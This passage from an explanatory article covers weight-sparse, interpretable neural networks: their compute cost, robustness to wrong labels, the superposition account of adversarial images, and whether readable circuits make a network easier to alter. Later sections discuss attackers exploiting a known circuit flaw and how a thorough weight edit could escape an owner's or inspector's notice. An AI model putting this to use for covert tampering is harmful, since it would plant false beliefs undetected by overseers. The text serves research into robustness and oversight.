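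Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If costs rose in proportion, a dense model that cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train in readable, sparse form. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to narrow this gap, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Forcing more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its performance worse. Larger models improved both circuit size and performance, but the group had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

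The quotation-mark circuit is also one of the easiest cases. The group chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. Circuits for harder tasks still contained neurons that served several functions. Nobody knows whether something like a medical judgment has such a short description.

Later work supports the basic finding. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines one of Gao and colleagues' models and a separate pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories. It reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, far more than in dense models. The effect therefore holds in more than one network, though all the networks were small.

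It is less certain that readability must require such a large sacrifice. Cammarata's retrained image model became readable through changes that engineers had introduced to improve learning. Zhang and colleagues lost only 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points of accuracy when they replaced an image network's ordinary features with more separate ones. But these results concern what individual neurons or features respond to. Gao and colleagues wanted people to be able to follow every step of a calculation, which is a much stronger requirement and probably demands a larger sacrifice.

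### Noise, wrong labels and misleading images

More readable features seem to tolerate noise better, at least in image networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled pictures, fixed its weights, and then trained a simple classifier on its features, deliberately giving some of the pictures wrong labels. They compared ordinary features with those from a sparse autoencoder and from non-negative training, which forbids negative activations and leads most units to respond to a single class of picture. The table shows accuracy on pictures from 100 classes.

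| Share of wrong labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Although 90% of the labels were wrong, the errors were spread evenly, so the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of picture. Of 1,000 pictures of dogs, about 100 would still have the label "dog", while each of the other 99 labels would appear on about nine. A classifier can therefore find the right answer if it follows the overall pattern and doesn't memorise individual pictures. Zhang and colleagues argue that separate features make memorising harder. More separate features also helped when they added random noise to the pictures and when they trained with few examples.

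The experiments described above are evidence about accidental labelling errors. They don't cover attacks, in which someone would choose wrong labels to serve a purpose instead of scattering them evenly. The more readable features were also sparser, and sparsity can discourage memorising whether or not anybody can interpret the features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) examines deliberate attacks, such as the one that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Superposition offers an explanation. Suppose 400 features each overlap slightly with the feature for "gibbon", with a dot product of 0.1. If an attacker raises each feature by 0.01, each adds only 0.001 to "gibbon", but together they add 0.4.

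To test this, they used toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When they made features rarer, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became easier to mislead. The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition and roughly halved the interference between features.

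The evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is less direct because nobody can count its true features or set the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders could reconstruct the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, as they would expect if those versions had less superposition. Misleading pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but resistance training could have made the activations easier to reconstruct in some other way. If Cammarata is right that image networks hardly use superposition, the results would need another explanation.

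*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), from a different group, also connects attacks to overlapping features, using toy models and public datasets. Gorton and Lewis cite supporting evidence from 2019, when Logan Engstrom and colleagues reported that networks trained to resist misleading images were noticeably easier to interpret. So making a system readable does not seem to require giving up this kind of robustness, contrary to the usual belief. If superposition is the main cause, improving either readability or resistance to attack reduces capability, because a network that stores fewer overlapping features stores less.

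A readable network can still be easy to fool. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits determines how deeply a list in a program is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers correctly predicted from the circuit that the model would misjudge nested lists that were long enough. Readability helped them find this weakness but did not create it, since dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An attacker could use the same knowledge, as could an owner who wanted to test or retrain the model before anyone else noticed.

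### Whether a readable network is easier to alter

The argument that readability weakens edit resistance is that people who can see where a network stores a fact know what to change. Someone with the quotation-mark diagram has only nine connections to consider. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match an existing dense one. They then changed a single signal in the sparse model, the one for the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. The rabbit experiment also began with a description that people could read and rewrite.

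Those experiments, though, changed activations for a single input, not the stored weights. They show that a readable representation can help people control a network's behaviour, but they don't measure how much harder a lasting change would have been without one.

Opacity seems to give little protection against tampering, since rank-one editing worked on models whose weights nobody could read. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that an editor doesn't need to know where facts are stored, so publishing a map of their locations wouldn't make a simple edit much easier.

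A map of the network might matter more for a thorough edit. Rank-one editing often leaves related answers inconsistent, so the owner may notice the change. Someone who could trace a false belief through the network might alter everything that depends on it, which would make the edit harder to detect by asking questions. The owner could use the same map to correct a mistake thoroughly. An owner who already understood a nine-connection circuit could also see what a change to it did, whereas a list of changed weights in a dense model usually reveals very little.

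Researchers still debate how these effects balance. Gao and colleagues' matched sparse and dense networks would suit a direct test because they perform about equally well on ordinary code. Researchers could make the same lasting change in both, with and without access to the circuit diagrams, and compare the effort required, the damage to other answers and the chance that an inspector notices the change.
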